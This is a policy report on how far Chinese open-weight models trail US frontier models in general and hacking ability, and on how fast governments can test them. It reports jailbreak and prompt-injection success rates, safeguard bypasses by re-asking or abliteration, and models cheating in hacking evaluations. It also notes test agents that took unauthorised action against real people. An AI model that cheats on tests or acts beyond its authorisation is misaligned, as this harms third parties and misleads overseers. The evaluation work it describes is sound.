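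Within a week, government testers had found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A private security firm, Irregular, got a slightly more impressive result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved some of the firm's hardest set of simulated attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve some of the attacks in early 2026. On that measure K3 was perhaps half a year behind the closed models, although they could keep up a long attack much more reliably.

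The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking: distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attack code, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. But a developer that spent less effort on hacking would get a similar pattern of test results, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

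K3's release was a surprise, as R1's had been, but the models themselves are less comparable. R1 took nearly a week to reach the Western media, while K3 was international news within a day. R1's weights were available immediately, and K3's were still to come. DeepSeek had also claimed wins over OpenAI's o1, whereas Moonshot conceded that two American models were better than K3.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

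CAISI needs to compare models that have taken different tests, because a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that was difficult in 2024 may be too easy for any model in 2026. A model's average score would depend heavily on which tests it took.

CAISI therefore borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and individual tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability. In the version that CAISI uses, the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

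$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures.

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If model A has $d$ more points than model B, then

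$$\text{odds}_A = 10^{d/400} \times \text{odds}_B$$

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 and gave it 800 points, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of success on any given task were $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, times V4's. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead means its odds were about three times V4's.

Take a task that V4 solves half the time. V4's odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success. The same calculation for an easier and a harder task gives these chances:

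| Task | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |

The three models score almost the same on easy tasks, and only harder tasks show the gap in ability between them. A developer can therefore publish accurate scores in the nineties that all seem to match the frontier, even when its model is less capable.

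In the last step, CAISI converts the gap in points into a gap in time. It plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a trend line through the American models that set a record at release, starting with o1. It does the same for Chinese models. The lag is how far back one has to go to find an American model with the same ability. For V4, that model was GPT-5.

One weakness of the method is that it gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. V4 does not fit that assumption well, since it was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at maths and much worse at hacking. Its score is a reasonable summary of the two results but does not accurately reflect its ability in either area.

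The other problem with measuring the lag in months is that the frontier does not move at a constant speed. If American developers start improving their models twice as fast, a Chinese developer that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in ability. McGuire suggested in April that this might already be happening, because American companies were using AI to speed up their own work.

### What CAISI found

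CAISI based its estimate of V4's eight-month lag on nine benchmarks in five fields, along with older results. V4 scored 96% or 97% on the three maths tests, slightly better than Opus 4.6, and was about level with it on science questions. It scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a private set of abstract puzzles. It was also well behind on difficult hacking challenges. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so V4's good maths results could not make up for its weak results in other fields.

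V4 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper American model that scored 749 points. V4 was even cheaper to run on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared.

GLM-5.2, released two months later, lagged by less. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. Using a separate statistical model for hacking, CAISI found it about level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. But on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

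The figures don't really show that Chinese developers gained two months on the frontier between April and June, because CAISI changed its tests between the two reports. It added the Chrome benchmark and dropped the abstract puzzles on which V4 had done badly. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI used for both models, GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on hacking challenges, where it scored 39% to V4's estimated 32%. The two were within about two percentage points on the other seven. GLM-5.2 was probably the better model, but part of the apparent gain may have come from the new mix of tests.

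### British and independent estimates

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months and described it as narrower than two years before. This was the institute's first published figure for the gap, and it came from outside data rather than the institute's own tests.

In July 2026 UK AISI published results from its own two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

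The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The best-known, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking.

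The institute estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. The longer figure deserves some caution because it relies on only a few ranges. The progress charts also don't show whether a model stalled in a long attack because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan.

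Barry found a lag of six to seven months using Epoch AI's hacking index, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. That is at the high end of the British range, though the two groups ran different tests on different models. Epoch is independent of both governments, so its result makes it less likely that one institute's choice of tasks created the gap.

The July figures showed that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models released before the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. UK AISI warned that its results could not show whether open models would make the same jump.

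### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By December, UK AISI had reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. It launched about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out about five months after. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

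Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 rather than training a new model from scratch. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. DeepSeek had used the same general approach to turn V3 into R1. K3 was well behind the American models on hacking in July, and K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks later.

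The hacking result is more striking because Moonshot had measured the model's skill at writing working attack code and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

K3.1 Pro came even closer to the frontier in general ability. On launch day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model that was open-weight, or about to become so, had scored so highly against the frontier before.

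Six weeks later, EconoTimes gave K3.1 Pro's score on the same index as 46 or 47, eight or nine points lower than before and 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models. New rivals could have widened the gap, but they could not have lowered K3.1 Pro's own score. Artificial Analysis may have revised the index, or the two reports may refer to different settings of the model. EconoTimes does not explain the drop. The October comparison is safer because all its scores come from the same day.

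The same article includes the shortest lag recorded for any of these models. On the Progress Index, a measure launched in late October, K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model 93 days after that model first reached that level. The article does not name the American model, and the index was only weeks old, so the figure is weak evidence that the overall lag has fallen to three months, although it fits the October scores.

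### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trailed the frontier vary widely. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months. Fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations put the American lead at about seven months, and CAISI put it at eight.

Developers' preference for tests that make their models look good explains only part of the difference. V4 matched Opus 4.6 on many public tests, but the questions and answers of a public test may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have trained it on very similar ones. V4 did poorly on both of the non-public tests in CAISI's suite. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company placed the model's programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found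 it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A low score on a private test does not prove that the developer trained on the public ones. PortBench also requires long stretches of independent work, which these models seem to be weak at whether or not they have seen the questions. Whatever the reason for a low score, the private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle new tasks.

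CAISI, an American agency, committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which made it harder to choose tests that favour American models. But its decision to give five fields equal weight was still a judgement. A university that mainly wants help with maths and science could reasonably regard V4 as equal to the best models of early 2026, while a bank worried about hackers should look at the hacking results and ignore the maths.

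Developers do not always overstate their results. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, just behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis later measured 67.2%. Before the weights came out, outsiders could test the model through Moonshot's service, but they could not be sure it was the same model the company would publish. Maier's warning in October that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until then was therefore too strong.

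Critics of the government figures complain instead that testers don't get the best performance out of unfamiliar models. A model's performance depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and how long it has to work. Testers have years of experience with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and much less with Z.ai's. UK AISI accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in July that its methods "likely slightly" underestimated open models because it had not tried to optimise their performance.

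Small choices in testing can affect a model's scores. GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% higher when CAISI's testers used a format for maths answers that Z.ai recommended. The testers also limited how much text a model could read and write on each agentic task, which disadvantages models that need a lot of text to reach an answer. The institutes had to leave out some of their usual tests of K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall hacking score rests on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

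CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. That rules out faulty installation, but it doesn't show that the testers found the best way to use the models for hacking.

If better preparation had raised V4's success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks of medium difficulty, its odds of success would have risen by half, which is worth about 70 points. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so adding 70 points would cut V4's lag from eight months to roughly seven. The lag would disappear only if testers had missed a great deal of V4's ability, although better preparation could matter more on long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

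In the hacking and general ability tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran with some of their outer safeguards switched off, so they may have done better than the versions customers pay for would. This is fair for comparing what the models can do, but it probably understates how close an open model comes to what an ordinary hacker can get from a closed one.

### Which releases were frontier-level?

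Kimi K2 Thinking was not near the frontier, except at maths. It was the best Chinese model at the time, but it did worse than GPT-5 on every hacking and programming test that CAISI ran.

DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were frontier-level on public tests of maths and science, where several models had nearly perfect scores. Across all fields, DeepSeek V4 was roughly eight months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 roughly six. Both were among the leading open-weight models, which people sometimes confuse with being at the overall frontier. GLM-5.3 may have been closer, but its only measured lag is Barry's figure of six to seven months on hacking.

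There is good evidence that Kimi K3 was at the frontier in front-end coding, where it led Arena's ranking for at least a day. The evidence is weaker for general ability, because the best of it at launch came from Moonshot, the model's developer. Kimi K3's hacking results were clearly below the frontier. Some headlines described it as equal to the best American models, which is more than Moonshot claimed.

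K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model in general ability. On the day it launched, only one of the leading American models scored higher on an independent index, and the lead was small. In hacking, it was about four months behind the frontier but level with Mythos 5. Since 4 November, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run K3.1 Pro.

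## How quickly can governments test a model they were not told about?

Since late 2025, British and American testers have usually published results on a major new Chinese model one to six weeks after its launch. The public waited more than eight months for a report on DeepSeek-R1, although CAISI had tested it within a week.

The table counts from the day the public could first use each model, even if the weights came later.

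| Model | Launch | Tests finished | Publication | Days from launch to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Within a week | 30 September 2025 (CAISI) | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 (CAISI) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 (CAISI) | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 (CAISI) | 31 |
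| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | By 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Not known | 17 September 2026 (CAISI) | 34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Not known | Around the start of December 2026 (UK AISI) | About 40 |

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 at launch, planning to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical write-up from the following week. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) dates CAISI's assessment to 17 September. By then, anyone with enough hardware could have been running the model for 23 days.

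The date for K3.1 Pro is an estimate. UK AISI did not list its assessment among its blog posts in late November, but had published it by early December. NIST's list of AI updates had no entry for K3.1 Pro in early December, but the list also seems to omit the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so CAISI may have published something that isn't on it.

CAISI never published assessments of some models. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models by August 2026, which matches the first five rows of the table and leaves out GLM-5. Britain published later than the US on the models both countries tested separately. UK AISI's first public results for V4 and GLM-5.2 came in mid-July, about twelve weeks after V4's release and a month after GLM-5.2's. But UK AISI had privately tested open-weight models released from January 2025 onwards. R1 was the best known model released in that period, so the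 institute may well have had unpublished results on it.

How long testing takes also depends on how much it covers. CAISI measured V4's abilities and running costs in a week but did not report on its safeguards. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took three weeks and also included tests of how the model handled dangerous requests and hidden instructions. The K3 assessment took a week and covered only hacking.

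### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek compared three of the company's models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest lead in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. It also found that one American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

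By September, DeepSeek's newest model, V3.1, needed testing more than R1 did. R1 solved about 17% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench and V3.1 solved 40%, according to CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking. An official who judged DeepSeek by R1 would have underestimated V3.1's score by more than half. The R1 score would have been useful and fairly reassuring in January, although CAISI has not said whether its first tests produced the same number.

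The report's announcement also included a political message from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He credited President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI had no such instruction when it first tested R1, which may explain part of the delay.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

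In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested K3 together and published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. None of the other assessments in the table came out before the weights did.

Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A program runs the exploit and checks for 16 signs of progress. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any code. The model's score is the share of all these signs that it achieves.

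UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 could often get partway to a working attack, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had used on earlier models. K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

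These averages overstate how much of the work the models completed. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, so a model that stops at step 17 has done less than half of the job.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. This conclusion is narrow because the simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

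Chance could also have affected the results, since the tests were small. A model that can complete the network attack 30% of the time has roughly a one-in-seven chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. A model that can fully exploit 5% of flaws like these has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring zero out of 41. Chance could therefore hide a modest ability, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between zero and 20.

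Changes in the test setup also affect scores. Earlier in July, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint assessment. K3 probably does outperform GLM-5.2, but the eight-point margin is less certain.

A hosting problem kept the institutes from running all their usual hacking tests on K3. They did not explain the problem, but the weights were not yet public, so they could not run the model on their own servers. Testing through a developer's service also gives the developer the test questions, which it could use to train its next model. That is a good reason to withhold the most valuable private tests, although the institutes did not cite it.

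The assessment does not cover biological or chemical weapons. CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 also do not measure whether those models could help someone make such weapons. The government may hold classified results, but the published assessments are mostly about hacking.

As of late November, UK AISI's list of posts did not include its planned fuller assessment of K3. By then, Moonshot had already replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro.

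### How a test can miss what a model can do

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly underestimated GLM-5.3's ability to write exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute used ExploitBench and gave each exploit up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points on its first run, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80.

The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it had not submitted any working exploit it might have written for them. The test software was also discarding most of the model's reasoning between messages. The testers changed three settings so that the model would reason before acting and could see its earlier reasoning, then ran both models again.

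GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34 points, nearly 14 times its first result, and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, which the institute included for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. The testers changed all three settings at once, so they could not tell which had the largest effect.

The Japanese testers were suspicious of the 0.61 score for GLM-5.3 because it was lower than the older model's. They could also compare it with results from Z.ai, which had reported about 8.70 points, and CAISI, which had measured about 9.8 by taking the best of three attempts at each task. A government in a hurry might have published the 0.61 and told the public that the model was harmless.

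CAISI guards against this kind of error by reproducing some of a developer's own scores, as it did for V4. A developer that gives advance notice can also tell the testers which settings to use.

The Japanese institute published its corrected results on 30 October, 66 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In a report on GLM-5.2 published on 2 October, it had concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The institute had measured GLM-5.2 reasonably well, but its conclusion about open-weight models was already out of date because GLM-5.3 had been available for more than five weeks.

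### What testers found about safeguards

Some safeguards are refusals that a developer trains into the model. Others, such as filters and monitoring, run on the developer's own servers.

In the September 2025 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's trained refusals were easy to get around. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it), compared with 8% for the American models. It was also about 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert it from a user's task. This weakness mainly endangers the model's users, because an attacker could make it send out their passwords.

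GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated criminal purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers used public jailbreaks. It also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack they tried, though it gave way sooner than the closed American models to attacks that a program had tailored to it. But CAISI reported that it never refused to write exploits when the request didn't mention a criminal purpose. Any developer would find it hard to decide which of these requests to refuse, because security staff also write exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous and whether a patch works.

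GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a high score does not mean the answers were correct.

Safeguards on other models did little to block hacking requests. K3 attempted exploits and the network attack despite its safeguards. V4 occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques itself, so the comparison with Claude needs some caution. The GLM-5.3 result is still consistent with what governments found for other Chinese models.

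None of these figures measures how well the safeguards would withstand someone altering the model. A person who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. The trained refusals are stored in the weights, which the person can change. A little further training can often undo the refusals, and a technique called abliteration removes them directly. CAISI (2026) therefore warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks.

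A more lasting approach might be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of this method on open-weight models that work with proteins. The method was effective, but the institute cautioned that further training might undo its effect.

Tests of safeguards are still useful because they show what a casual user can get by asking and help companies decide which filters to add before offering the model to customers. Tests of what the model can do are a better guide to what a capable attacker could get from it.

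### What slows the testers down

Very large models are hard to host. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up a byte, as in the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI uses, has 141 gigabytes, so testers would need at least 20 of them to load the model. CAISI can rent chips from cloud companies, but someone has to find enough of them, set up the software and check that the model is working properly.

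Running the tests is cheap by comparison. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. The Japanese institute's full run of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench cost about $680 and took around 74 hours of computing time in total, but testers can finish sooner by running many tasks at once.

The bigger expense is expert staff, who have to build the tests and interpret the results. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a raw score isn't reliable on its own. Staff also have to keep the tests from doing harm. During a routine UK AISI hacking test in 2026, the AI agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since changed its security.

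The former State Department official who described the R1 delay argued in Just Security that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. That is six times CAISI's current budget. The $60 million figure is one person's estimate, and the article doesn't break it down.

The same official says the Commerce Department's leaders caused the delay in publishing the R1 results. If so, more money would not have sped up publication. CAISI released later reports faster. It finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published nine days later, and it published the V4 results within about a week of starting. The AI Action Plan may have helped by making publication part of CAISI's job.

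CAISI has also published findings that are awkward for Washington, including the high score it gave GLM-5.3. But the department that withheld the R1 results still oversees CAISI and could withhold results again.

### Testing before and after release

Testers who can download a model's weights after release have some advantages that they may not get from a cooperative developer. On their own servers, they can study the model's internals, retrain it and remove its refusals without asking permission. They can also keep their test questions secret from the developer. Other researchers can download the same weights and check the results.

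Governments have not always removed a model's trained refusals before testing it, even when they could. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place when it measured the model's abilities. That probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because the model did not refuse to write exploits, but it could matter a great deal in a test of biological weapons knowledge.

Before release, the developer can explain how the model was trained and help testers set it up. More importantly, the developer can still act on what they find by strengthening the safeguards, delaying the launch or deciding not to publish the weights. After the weights are out, the same findings mainly help people defend themselves.

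Staged release gives governments some time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot and Z.ai have left a gap of 11 or 12 days, which is long enough for a test that takes a week but not for one that takes a month. K3 is the only model the institutes have managed to test in that gap, and they did not run all of their tests.

Advance access does not necessarily give the public results sooner. The British and American institutes published their pre-release tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after its release, and their tests of o1 about two weeks after its release. These results came out no sooner after release than the V4 and K3 assessments, but the institutes had done the testing while Anthropic and OpenAI could still change their models.

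## Can governments see a release coming without being told?

Testers can prepare for a model only if they know it is coming. Public evidence often suggests that a Chinese developer will have a stronger model within a few months, but it rarely gives a date. The best dates have come from developers that launched a model on their own service and announced when they would release the weights.

| Sign | How early it appears | How reliable it has been |
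|---|---|---|
| Technical papers and earlier models | Weeks to months | Good on what is possible, poor on dates |
| Previews and launches to subscribers | Three days to two months | Good, because people can use the model |
| Anonymous test versions | As long as the trial lasts | Poor, because the maker may be unknown |
| Press reports | Weeks to months | Mixed |
| Early access for chip makers | Unknown | No known warning |
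| Chinese regulatory filings | Before a new service opens | No known warning |
| Chip and data-centre tracking | Months | Better for new base models than for upgrades |
| Intelligence collection | Unknown | Secret |
| Staged release | 11 to 14 days | Good so far, but the developer can stop doing it |

### Papers, previews and earlier models

DeepSeek revealed a lot about R1 before releasing it, with a preview two months ahead and a mention in the V3 report about four weeks ahead. Z.ai seems to have published no new paper before GLM-5.3. On GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, Z.ai asks researchers to cite the February paper on GLM-5 instead.

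Subscribers sometimes get a model before the public does. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to customers of its programming subscription on 13 June 2026, three days before the public release, according to LatestLY. Three days is enough time to find staff and rent chips, but CAISI did not finish its assessment until 22 days after the weights came out.

An existing model is often the best clue to the next one. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2, using the same base model and improving it only through post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. DeepSeek released R1 about four weeks after V3, and Moonshot took 14 weeks to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro. An analyst who sees a strong new open-weight model could therefore reasonably expect a much better version in one to three months. However, this estimate is based on only three successes, and many models never get a successor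 that would concern governments.

The size of the improvement is harder to predict. Z.ai wrote on the model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected". An outsider without the training results could hardly have predicted it more accurately.

### The anonymous model called Ox Alpha

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public platform under an invented name, so that people judge it without knowing its maker. In summer 2026, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.ai later confirmed the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the Flash weights in the same week that it confirmed the model's identity, so the confirmation gave governments almost no warning.

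Officials could have tested Ox Alpha while it was still anonymous. But they would have been sending their test questions to an unknown company and would not have known whom to ask about its plans.

Even an observer who correctly guessed who made Ox Alpha would have learned little about the larger model, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, against 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and it accepts images, which GLM-5.3 does not. A weak hacking score for Ox Alpha would have been a poor reason to expect a weak score from GLM-5.3.

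### Press reports and forecasts

Press reports have a mixed record. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was expected in November 2026 but may not arrive until 2027. Journalists did better on Chinese policy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July AI conference in Shanghai, found that the heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, although press reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. By 29 October the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI was explaining China's "new AI export controls" in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and said they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. The journalists were closer to the truth than the executives, but none of this showed when a particular model would come out.

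Few published forecasts are specific enough to check. In a June headline on GLM-5.2, LatestLY reported that Z.ai was aiming for "Mythos-class" abilities by early 2027, but it didn't define the term. The forecast proved too cautious for at least some kinds of hacking. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but well behind at turning them into attacks. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, and K3.1 Pro's weights were public by early November.

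Leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a broader warning on 22 June. They said AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GLM-5.3 launched less than eight weeks later. The warning was useful for deciding whether to spend money on defence, but too general to help a testing team schedule its work for August.

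A simple calculation would have predicted the timing of two releases fairly well. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model with similar skills would be expected between August and November. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, and Fasano and colleagues judged that it, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. For Mythos 5, released in June, the same calculation gives October to January, and K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October.

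UK AISI did not offer its estimate as a forecast, and two hits are a small sample. A window of three or four months can still help a government plan its budget and hiring, even if the developer and the exact week are unknown.

### Chips, filings and intelligence

Governments can try to track the chips used for training. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese developers therefore still relied largely on Blackwell-class Nvidia hardware or its equivalent for frontier training, which they accessed through partners outside China. Western officials can look for these arrangements, because data-centre owners abroad know who rents their machines.

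But a rental record shows how much computing a customer bought, not what the resulting model can do. Some of the work also takes place on other hardware. Z.ai has said that it trained some of its models on Huawei chips, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article carried by ChinaTechNews.

Chip tracking is most promising for detecting a new base model, which takes a long training run on many chips. It is much less useful for detecting upgrades of existing models, such as R1, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, which were among the releases governments most needed to hear about.

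Chip makers may see a model before its release, because engineers often have to adapt software before a new model runs well on a particular chip. The instructions published with GLM-5.3 covered Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei may have had an early copy. But GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2, so the older software may have worked unchanged. Either way, Huawei has no reason to tell the US or British government about a coming release.

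Chinese filing rules give officials in Beijing some information about new AI services before they open to the public. Foreign governments can read the lists of approved services, but these are a poor guide to new versions of chatbots already listed. A developer can also publish weights abroad without opening a new service at home. No publicly known warning of the releases discussed here came from a filing.

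There is even less public evidence of what intelligence agencies can see. In June 2026, Axios called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. But that was a journalist's judgement, and an agency with good sources would have wanted to keep them quiet.

Agencies also have little time. In *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, Lambert (2026), an informed outsider, guessed that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If he is right, a spy who learned that a Z.ai model was finished would be only days ahead of the public, and an agency that wanted more time would have to monitor the training itself. Z.ai's public two-week delay would then have given governments more time with a finished model than a secret source could.

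### Why Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3

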